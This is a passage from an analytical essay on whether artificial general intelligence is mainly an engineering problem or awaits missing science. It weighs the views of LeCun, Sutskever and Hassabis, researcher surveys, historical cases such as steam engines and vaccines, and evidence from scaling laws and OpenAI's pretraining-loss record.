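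One of his arguments is about data. In talks in early 2024 he estimated that a large language model learned from about 10¹³ word fragments of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow of information from the eyes at 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

By this estimate, the child has taken in more than fifty times as much data as the model, and that data shows how the physical world behaves. LeCun has since cut his estimate of the visual data tenfold and raised his estimate of the text, which makes the two totals about equal. The comparison was already doubtful, because people born blind grow up just as intelligent without visual data.

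He has also argued that errors build up. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each word fragment, the chance that a text of n fragments is entirely right is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is one in a thousand, a text of 1,000 fragments has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 fragments has almost no chance. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices and corrects them. Reasoning models often notice and correct their errors, and they have since settled open problems in mathematics, which they could hardly have done if errors accumulated in this way.

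LeCun's argument about planning has held up better. People can imagine the results of different actions before choosing one. This requires a world model, an internal representation that predicts what actions or other events will cause. LeCun wants to train one mainly on video. No model could predict every pixel of the next frame, because details like the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable, so his design compresses each scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. To plan, the system would search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result comes closest to its goal.

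In 2025 his team at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could guide a robot arm to pick up and place objects in laboratories that did not appear in its training data. The result shows that the approach works for simple actions, but it is very far from showing that the approach leads to general intelligence.

Alan Mackworth chaired the chapter on robotics and embodied intelligence in AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He goes further than LeCun in saying that an agent cannot learn how to act just by reading text or watching video, and has to interact with the world. But he sees no intrinsic obstacle to building such an agent, and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. So someone can share most of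 LeCun's criticism and still think that much of the remaining work is engineering.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company built around this approach, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He now stands to gain financially if language models fail, as Altman does if they succeed.

In October 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". He noted that this agreed with Altman, who had just written that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. But LeCun added that his own estimate, unlike Altman's, had a long tail, because things in AI almost always take longer than people expect.

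### Sutskever and the age of research

Ilya Sutskever did as much as anyone to establish the case for scaling. He co-wrote the 2012 paper that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images, and was later OpenAI's chief scientist while it built its early GPT models. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and the next five years an age of scaling, when companies could spend money on a known recipe at low risk. He thought the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He said that making everything a hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

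His main reason is that models generalise much worse than people. Models score very well on hard tests and then make odd mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the programmer points this out. Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. He suspected that developers make models like the first student by designing training tasks to resemble the tests.

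One reply is that evolution gave people a head start that models have to make up with data. Sutskever accepted this for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and evolution has not had time to prepare us for those. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, which researchers could in principle discover. The evidence is not conclusive, because general abilities that evolved for other purposes may also help with mathematics.

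Sutskever said that he had ideas about the missing principle but that competition prevented him from discussing them, which makes his position difficult to assess. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by then and had no product. He argued that this was enough because testing a discovery takes little computing power. The 2012 image network ran on two graphics chips, and the research that produced the transformer used at most 64. If he is right, a large engineering project is needed only after the scientific discoveries have been made.

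A few days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in about five to twenty years.

### Hassabis and the last one or two breakthroughs

Hassabis calls for the least new science. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, he told Kantrowitz that continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training and retain what is learned, "has not been cracked yet". He also wanted better memory and more efficient use of context. He expects researchers to add these to present models, whereas LeCun would replace the models. In the interview that Versolexis transcribed, Hassabis left open whether any breakthroughs were missing, saying he would back Google to make future ones "if there are any missing ones".

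This caution fits how he has run DeepMind. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, the lab once developed language models, game-playing systems and brain-inspired designs at the same time, and moved its resources when scaling began to work. The caution also makes his view hard to refute, since he can accept almost any mixture of scaling and invention.

His dates have moved a long way in a short time. The table combines estimates from 24matins and The Paper.

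| When he said it | His estimate | When AGI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, with a year's margin |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

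The October estimate comes from a profile in the Wall Street Journal's magazine, which had named him its technology innovator of the year. Kanchwala quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," but warns that news outlets disagree about the earlier figures. One outlet, for instance, reports that he had shortened his estimate to three to five years by the start of 2026, when he was still giving longer estimates in public.

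In ten months, the early end of his range moved about two years closer and the late end about six. That is surprising given that he thinks discoveries are missing. If the chance of making a discovery stays the same each month, ten months without it should push the expected date ten months later. The October range is also oddly narrow. Under the same assumption, the chance that a single discovery comes between two and three years from now is at most 15%, whatever the average wait. If two discoveries must be made one after the other, the chance that the second comes in that year is at most 22%.

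Hassabis presumably has more to go on than this simple model, which assumes that nobody can see a discovery coming. As the head of a laboratory, he may know about unpublished work that has almost succeeded. He may also have meant two to three years as his best guess, with a good chance of a later date. 24matins attributes his growing confidence partly to agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of steps with tools. Agents have improved, but an agent can work well for a day without learning anything lasting from its work.

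According to 24matins, he acknowledged in May that he was using a more urgent tone to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI seriously. Some changes in the dates he gives for AGI may therefore reflect that aim rather than new technical evidence, even if he believes the dates.

The article pairs his October forecast with obstacles he had named in April, including continual learning, memory, and models that solve hard mathematics but then fail at elementary logic. He may now consider some of these closer to solved. His company said that AGI was close when it opened a research institute in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

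Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun all think that something may be missing, but their estimates for AGI range from two to twenty years, and LeCun allows that it could take longer. The date each expects depends on how close he thinks the missing discovery is.

### What other researchers think

The most quoted evidence that this is the majority view is a survey in the 2025 AAAI report. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Some news reports narrowed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* made it about large language models, but current approaches also include other kinds of model and training.

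Live Science also gave the result as 76% of 475 researchers. In total, 475 people took the survey, but they chose which topics to answer questions on. Reasoning was chosen by 55%, public perceptions of AI by 36% and embodied AI by 31%. If the share for AGI was in the same range, about 150 to 260 people answered the question. With samples of that size, the margin of error from chance alone would be five to seven percentage points, which would leave a clear majority.

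Self-selection could matter much more, because people with strong doubts about AGI may have been keener to answer. The sample also leaned towards academia, which about two-thirds of the 475 respondents gave as their main affiliation. Another 19% named a corporate research laboratory, and a fifth of all respondents were students. Many of the people who know the largest models best work for the companies that train them, though these people also have the most to gain from scaling.

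A larger problem is that the survey does not separate people who think a fundamental principle is missing from those who expect a series of ordinary improvements. Altman thinks AGI needs a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs, so he too could have called scaling current approaches alone unlikely to yield it. The survey also records opinions from before March 2025, when the report was published, and "current approaches" have changed since then.

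Most respondents (62%) also said that for a system to reason like a person, at least half of it would have to consist of symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic of the kind McCarthy favoured. This gives some idea of what they thought was missing, and it was probably related to the doubts about scaling. The progress of language models in mathematics since then makes their answer look less likely to be right.

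An older and much larger survey, run by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts in late 2023, asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If the chance of success is the same every year, a 50% chance within 24 years implies an 11% chance within four, so the combined forecast looks very much like a forecast for a single discovery. But averaging thousands of conflicting opinions tends to produce a wide spread anyway, and few of the respondents are likely to have reasoned this way.

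Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who served on the AAAI panel, criticized the way companies had pursued scaling as much as its prospects. In comments quoted by TechSpot, he called the vast investment in scaling misplaced because nobody had made a comparable effort to understand what was going on.

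## The view that AGI is being built ahead of its theory

Russell's complaint leaves open whether developers could build AGI without understanding it. A third view, alongside the engineering and missing-science ones, is that developers lack the governing principles but may reach AGI anyway by trying things, measuring the results and keeping what works. People describe deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, this way more often than AGI, but the implication for AGI is fairly clear.

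Practice was ahead of theory for a few years with Rocketdyne's injector. The steam engine and vaccination each went much longer without a theory, and one was far more successful than the other during that time.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first widely used steam engine in 1712. His engine relied on atmospheric pressure, which experimenters with vacuum pumps had already demonstrated. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere pushed the piston into the near-vacuum that remained. But nobody had a theory of how much work a given amount of heat could do. The engine turned less than 1% of the energy in its coal into useful work.

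Around 1770 the engineer John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, varied one part at a time, and roughly doubled the work that a Newcomen engine got from its coal. James Watt had already found a larger saving. While repairing a model engine in Glasgow, he noticed that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after each jet of cold water, and in 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Watt could draw on Newtonian science, which public lectures and books had spread by then, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*. But he had no theory of how efficient an engine could be.

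From 1811 the managers of Cornish mines published monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Engineers copied the more efficient designs, and by the 1840s Cornish engines did roughly ten times as much work per bushel as the Newcomen engines of the 1760s.

Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, published the missing theory in 1824, though few engineers read it for decades. In its modern form, it sets a limit on the share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

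maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

The temperatures are measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K) can never be more than 16% efficient. Steam at 180°C raises the limit to 31%. Engineers had already found by trial that high-pressure steam, which is hotter, saved coal. Carnot's theory explained why. It also implied that replacing steam with another fluid would not raise the limit, so inventors could rule out some designs before anyone had built them.

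### One vaccine for eighty years

Eighteenth-century doctors knew that people who survived smallpox did not usually catch it again, and they sometimes deliberately infected patients with a small dose. Country people believed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, were safe from smallpox. In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English doctor, put matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. He exposed the boy to smallpox six weeks later, and the boy stayed well.

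Jenner did not know that microbes cause infectious diseases, let alone that a virus causes smallpox or that the body makes antibodies. He believed that protection lasted for life, and doctors learned otherwise only when vaccinated adults began to catch smallpox. He also could not explain how to make a vaccine against a second disease, because his method used a mild relative of smallpox and most diseases have no such relative.

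The next vaccine made in a laboratory came in 1879, when Louis Pasteur found that old cultures of the chicken cholera bacterium protected hens without killing them. He could then try to weaken other microbes, and had vaccines for anthrax by 1881 and rabies by 1885. Pasteur had the germ theory of disease but still no good theory of immunity, since researchers did not discover antibodies until 1890. *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, a set of slides by Richard Nelson, lists the vaccines of this period as an effective approach with "a shallow scientific base".

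Immunology later let researchers choose which part of a microbe to expose the body to. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome, before anyone had tested the vaccine on an animal. Immunologists now know a great deal, but gaps remain, and there is still no effective vaccine against HIV.

### Why trial and error works, and why it stalls

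The Nobel Prize's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) summarizes the research for which Mokyr, an economic historian, shared the 2025 prize in economics. He argued that innovations keep leading to further innovations only if people have scientific explanations of why the earlier ones work.

Mokyr (2002), in *Useful Knowledge as an Evolving System*, starts from techniques, which are instructions for making or doing something, like recipes. Each technique rests on what people know about the natural regularities it uses, which he calls its epistemic base. In the extreme case, people know only that the technique works. Inventors can find such techniques by accident or by long trial and error, but they have difficulty adapting them, and improvement tends to stop "fairly soon after their emergence".

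Mokyr (2004), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, compares a fixed epistemic base (the understanding behind a technique) to a fixed input in production, such as a field that a farmer cannot enlarge. Each worker added to the field raises the harvest by less than the one before. Likewise, each inventor added to a technique that nobody understands brings a smaller gain, and there may be an upper limit. Understanding also saves effort by showing which paths are dead ends. Some of the best minds of the seventeenth century, including Isaac Newton, tried to turn base metals into gold, but by the nineteenth century chemists knew enough not to try.

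Luck also becomes less useful over time. Mokyr (1999) argues in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that someone ignorant of the underlying science becomes less likely to invent something as problems grow more complex and people use up the easy finds.

But a technique can help widen its own base of knowledge. In slides for his Nobel lecture, Mokyr (2025) gave the example of the improved microscope, which let biologists see bacteria clearly, and called X-ray crystallography one of the most useful techniques for science. Pasteur's work depended on the microscope, so better instruments helped end the long wait after Jenner.

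Mokyr's account fits vaccination better than steam. Steam engines improved for more than a century before engineers used thermodynamics. Mokyr can answer that a technique's base includes any known regularity, not just formal science, so Smeaton's measurements widened it. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to test, because whenever a technique keeps improving, someone can say its base must have grown.

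Nelson's account helps to explain the difference. In *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002), he argued that a technology can keep advancing on weak science if people can produce variations, recognise and judge them, and copy the good ones. Cornish engineers could do all of this. Jenner's successors could see whether vaccination worked and copy it, but they could not produce variations, because they had only cowpox.

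The third rule Sarewitz and Nelson proposed in 2008 is that research should improve a standard core that already exists. Alchemists had no such core. They could try endless variations and easily test whether they had made gold, but none of their methods made even a little of it. No chemical reaction changes one element into another, so no number of trials would have been enough. In the article that Arizona State University summarises, Sarewitz and Nelson advised that research on a problem that fails the rules should count as a long-term search for basic knowledge, with a significant chance of failure.

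### The alchemy dispute

Researchers argued publicly in 2017 about which of these cases deep learning resembles. That December, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Synced, 2017). According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but were poorly understood. François Chollet, who later created the ARC tests, similarly complained about "cargo-cult practices" in a *Science* report quoted in Bownds's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018).

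LeCun replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He wrote that inventions had almost always come before the theory that explained them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane as examples. He said that attacking deep learning for its lack of theory was like "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

"Almost always" is too strong. Physicists understood fission before anyone built a bomb, and James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied radio waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced any. LeCun had a better argument from the history of his own field. He recalled that researchers had lost over a decade by abandoning neural networks, despite good results, for methods with theoretical guarantees. They had done so largely because nobody could prove that training a neural network would succeed.

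LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their language suggests. LeCun agreed that the field needed better understanding. Rahimi said in *Response to Yann LeCun* that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let researchers explain their insights to one another.

Unlike alchemy, deep learning has a working core, since it already recognises images, writes programs and proves theorems. It is less clear whether this is a working core for AGI, and LeCun himself doubts that language models are. Someone can believe that practice usually leads theory and still doubt that a particular practice will reach its goal.

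### How far theory has caught up

In the most thorough recent assessment, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging but concede that it plays little part in everyday practice. More than eight years after Rahimi's talk, they call the training and use of large models "more alchemy than science".

Deep learning meets Nelson's conditions unusually well. As Simon and colleagues point out, researchers can record every weight in a network and every change training makes to it, and experiments are fairly cheap and quick. Many tasks also produce a clear score, as Cornish engines did.

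The largest models are expensive and slow to train, so developers need to know whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Results from small versions of earlier machines did not always hold at full size. Watt's model steam engine wasted proportionately more heat than a full-sized engine because a small cylinder has more surface for its volume, and Rocketdyne found that it could not simply enlarge a smaller rocket injector.

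Theory has helped here. Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. Developers used to find that the best learning rate changed as they made a network wider. Theorists studied what happens as the width grows without limit, and worked out how to separate the learning rate into two parts:

learning rate = η₀ × width^c

The theory supplies the exponent c. Developers find η₀ by trial on a small model and then use the same η₀ on a large one. When researchers used this method to train language models of several widths, the best η₀ stayed nearly constant. But strictly, the theory applies only to infinitely wide networks, and researchers only partly understand why it works so well for real ones.

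Another result comes from the shape of the error during training. Imagine the error as a bowl with curvature λ, where the lowest point is the best setting of a weight. A training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from that point by

1 − ηλ.

If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is less than −1, so each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. Yet when researchers trained networks on all their data at every step, the error kept falling even though the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and hovered there. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

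Theorists have made less progress on explaining why a trained network does well on examples it has not seen. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised all the labels. The same kind of network learns useful patterns when the labels are real, so its size and design alone do not explain why it generalises. Many researchers believe that training favours simple solutions, but according to Simon and colleagues, they have made this idea precise only in very specific settings.

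This gap matters for AGI because Amodei is counting on generalisation and Sutskever finds it lacking. With a good theory, we might be able to tell which of them is right. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to be able to solve ten open problems, including this one, within about a decade, but think a full account of large language models will take considerable time. If AGI arrives when Altman or Hassabis predicts, it will probably come before a theory that explains it.

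### How long trial and measurement takes

The time needed depends mostly on how many trials people can run. If each trial has a chance p of success, and a team runs r trials a year, the average wait is

1/(p × r) years.

Suppose each trial has a one in a thousand chance of success. A team that runs ten trials a day will wait 100 days on average, while a team that can run only one a year will wait a thousand years. Real research usually goes faster, because people build on partial successes, but the number of trials still matters a great deal.

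Developers can run thousands of small experiments in the time it takes to train one of the largest models. If small experiments are a good guide to what large models will do, AGI could come soon through trial and error, even if nobody understands the result. If some missing ability appears only at full scale, or only after months of use, developers will get far fewer useful trials.

They may also be searching where there is nothing to find. Suppose developers are 90% sure that their general method can produce AGI, and that if it can, each trial has a one in a thousand chance. After n failures, the odds that the method can work are

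9 × 0.999ⁿ to 1.

These odds fall to even only after about 2,200 failures, more than twice the number of trials the developers expected to need. That many trials would take seven months at ten a day, but more than 180 years at one a month. Until then, repeated failure looks much the same whether the method cannot work or the developers have been unlucky.

Partial progress does not remove this problem. Without Carnot's formula, which came later, an engineer in 1800 whose improvements were getting smaller could not tell whether the engine was near its limit or whether nobody had yet thought of the next good idea. AI developers have no equivalent formula for general intelligence, so progress towards AGI could stall without warning, even after years of rapid gains. It could also restart just as suddenly, as it did for neural networks.

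### Whether this is only engineering under another name

One objection is that trial and measurement are what engineers normally do. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post about the dispute, reports that LeCun made this objection, saying that what Rahimi called alchemy was engineering. The history of aircraft partly supports him. Nelson cites the historian Walter Vincenti, who found that even aircraft designers with a great deal of science nearly always go beyond what they fully understand, and have to learn from experience whether a design is satisfactory.

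The reply is that engineers who know the governing principles can predict a good deal about a design that nobody has tried. Nelson writes that strong science lets inventors see well beyond current practice and test ideas cheaply with pilot plants, wind tunnels or computer models. Newcomen had no theory from which to make such forecasts, but Rudolf Diesel had thermodynamics, and in 1893 he published an engine design he had worked out from it. He had to change much of the design before the engine would run, but by 1897 it turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, well above what steam engines of the time achieved.

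By this standard, deep learning is partly engineering. Developers can often choose the learning rate for a large model before training it, but they cannot similarly work out what size or kind of network would amount to AGI.

The difference is one of degree, but it affects what a forecaster can claim. Calling AGI an engineering problem implies that someone can estimate the remaining work, while calling it practice ahead of theory implies only that people have a productive way of searching. If the search succeeds, AGI will not have needed the missing theory, but if it stalls, AGI may turn out to have been science-limited all along, as vaccines for diseases other than smallpox were in Jenner's day.

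## Whether scaling trends do the work of known principles

People who call AGI an engineering problem rely more on measured trends than on theory. A trend can be enough to plan by, as it was for the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team stacked uranium and graphite in layers and counted neutrons as the pile grew. Each neutron gave rise to k more on average, so the pile multiplied the stray neutrons already in it by

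1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k).

The physicists knew from theory that the chain reaction would sustain itself once k reached 1. At that point, one divided by the neutron count would reach zero. They plotted a version of this reciprocal as they added layers and extended the curve to zero to estimate how many layers they would need. They finished the 57th layer on the night of 1 December, and the pile ran the next day.

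Fermi's team had a trend and knew which point on it meant success. AI developers have some very regular trends, but to plan for AGI in the same way, they would need to know how far to extend those trends.

### Predicting a model's loss

The best-known trends are scaling laws, empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, training data and training computation. The error is usually pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The loss is the average of these values over every word fragment in the text.

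*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reported that loss fell along smooth curves as model size, data or computation increased, in some cases over more than seven powers of ten. It recommended that a developer with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow about equally. They summarised the results in one formula:

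loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of word fragments it learns from. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can be certain what word a writer will choose next. The team's measurements gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

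DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion fragments. The formula puts its loss at

1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99.

For roughly the same computation, DeepMind could train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion fragments, with a predicted loss of

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Hoffmann's team built the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI says it accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. Both teams used a measured regularity to plan an expensive model before building it, which is much of what engineers want from a principle.

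But Kaplan's team had also measured a smooth trend, and developers who followed it built models that were too large for their data. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed this partly on the earlier team having used the same learning-rate schedule for all its models. A curve fitted to experiments holds for the methods used in those experiments, and it may not be obvious which details of the methods matter.

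The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Ten times as much computation, divided optimally between model size and data, removes about 30% of the loss above E. Starting from Chinchilla's loss of 1.94, the first tenfold increase would lower the loss by about 0.07 and the next by about 0.05. If computation grew fourfold every year, each year's fall in loss would be about a fifth smaller than the previous year's.

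### The fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. He therefore considered loss a key measure of progress.

The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the abilities listed for each level in 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability that a model gave to the fragment that came next.

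| Pretraining loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI connects with that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

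These losses are lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI measured them on a sample of its own code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then examined how fast the loss had fallen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead.

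A forecast now depends heavily on which rate the forecaster chooses. Going from 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of the range where OpenAI expects new abilities, would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one. Someone who extended the trend at the end of 2025 would have badly underestimated progress in 2026.

The acceleration doesn't refute the scaling laws, because they relate loss to computation and data, while OpenAI's chart has dates along the bottom. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computation there instead. If the newer models lay on the old curve, the improvement would have come from more computation, and if they lay well below it, from better methods or data.

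Some of the pattern may be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected an artefact and that OpenAI acknowledged having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If a new method produces 10% fewer fragments from the same text, the loss per fragment rises by 11% even if the model predicts the text equally well. This could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger than it was.

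### New ideas or a steady flow of improvements

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it solved the problem, and its next models benefited all at once from two years of research and from computing capacity that it had not been able to use. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

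If gw is right, neither of METR's two rates predicts future progress well, because the slow years and the fast months are part of the same process. Loss fell by about 0.06 a year over the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76. At that rate, reaching 0.69 would take a little over a year.

The gain would also be mostly engineering, and some evidence suggests that earlier gains were too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they would multiply efficiency by about 44, nearly doubling it each year. Much of the improvement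 in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better, and developers can find better filters by trying them and measuring the results.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Many design changes kept large models from breaking down during training, which let developers use computation that would otherwise have been wasted, but didn't make a small model more efficient. The experiment was too small to measure that benefit. Careful filtering of training text may also matter less for large models, which have room for mediocre text as well as good text.

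In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the forecaster Davidson (2026) illustrates the same difficulty with a hypothetical design. It makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who tested it only on small models might well discard it.

Engineers also need ideas, so the fact that researchers keep having them doesn't make AGI science-limited. Whether the ideas arrive predictably matters more. In Patel and Han's experiment, pretraining improved through many small steps, somewhat like the weapons in Project Hindsight, but OpenAI's record is much less steady. Even if every improvement was ordinary, the company's loss fell only a little for more than three years and then fell very quickly.

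Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. If they do, current scaling trends will be a poor guide to later progress.

### The gap between loss and ability

Even if forecasters could predict loss perfectly, they would still have to work out what a model with that loss could do. Loss is an average, so very different improvements can lower it equally. Suppose a proof has 1,000 fragments, ten of which contain the decisive step, and a model gives each of those ten a probability of 1% and each of the others 50%. Raising the ten to 50% lowers the loss by about 0.039. Raising the other 990 from 50% to 52% lowers it by almost the same amount, but only the first improvement helps the model find the proof.

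We can learn less from OpenAI's list of abilities than it seems, because the company matched abilities to losses after seeing what its models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. 杨 reports that people don't have tests for the abilities OpenAI expects at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

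No one knows how close those values are to the floor for OpenAI's code, which is E in Hoffmann's formula. According to 杨, Pachocki acknowledged this and noted that small falls near the floor could bring large gains in intelligence. The floor also affects how much computation a fall requires. If Hoffmann's exponents apply to this data, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about three times as much computation with a floor of 0.3, and about 40 times as much with a floor of 0.6. Estimating a floor is hard even with published results. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula in 2024, they got 1.82 for E instead of 1.69.

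Loss also leaves out whatever a model gains after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trained o3 to reason at length before answering. Loss alone would also miss almost all the progress made in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out, OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little.

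OpenAI is not unusual in this. Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose an estimated 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was unsure whether this estimate would apply to the leading companies' closed models.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

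The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend but two broad indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use several output fragments. Pretraining loss scores one fragment at a time, so it would not measure a model's skill at building an answer over thousands of them. METR presented this as a lightly reviewed research note, so we don't yet have a settled explanation for the largest change in the record.

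Trends also differ somewhat between measures of ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. The fourth was based on a test in which models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions.

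### Time horizons

Another approach is to measure ability directly and extrapolate the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on every task, usually six times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

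chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the horizon, and s controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

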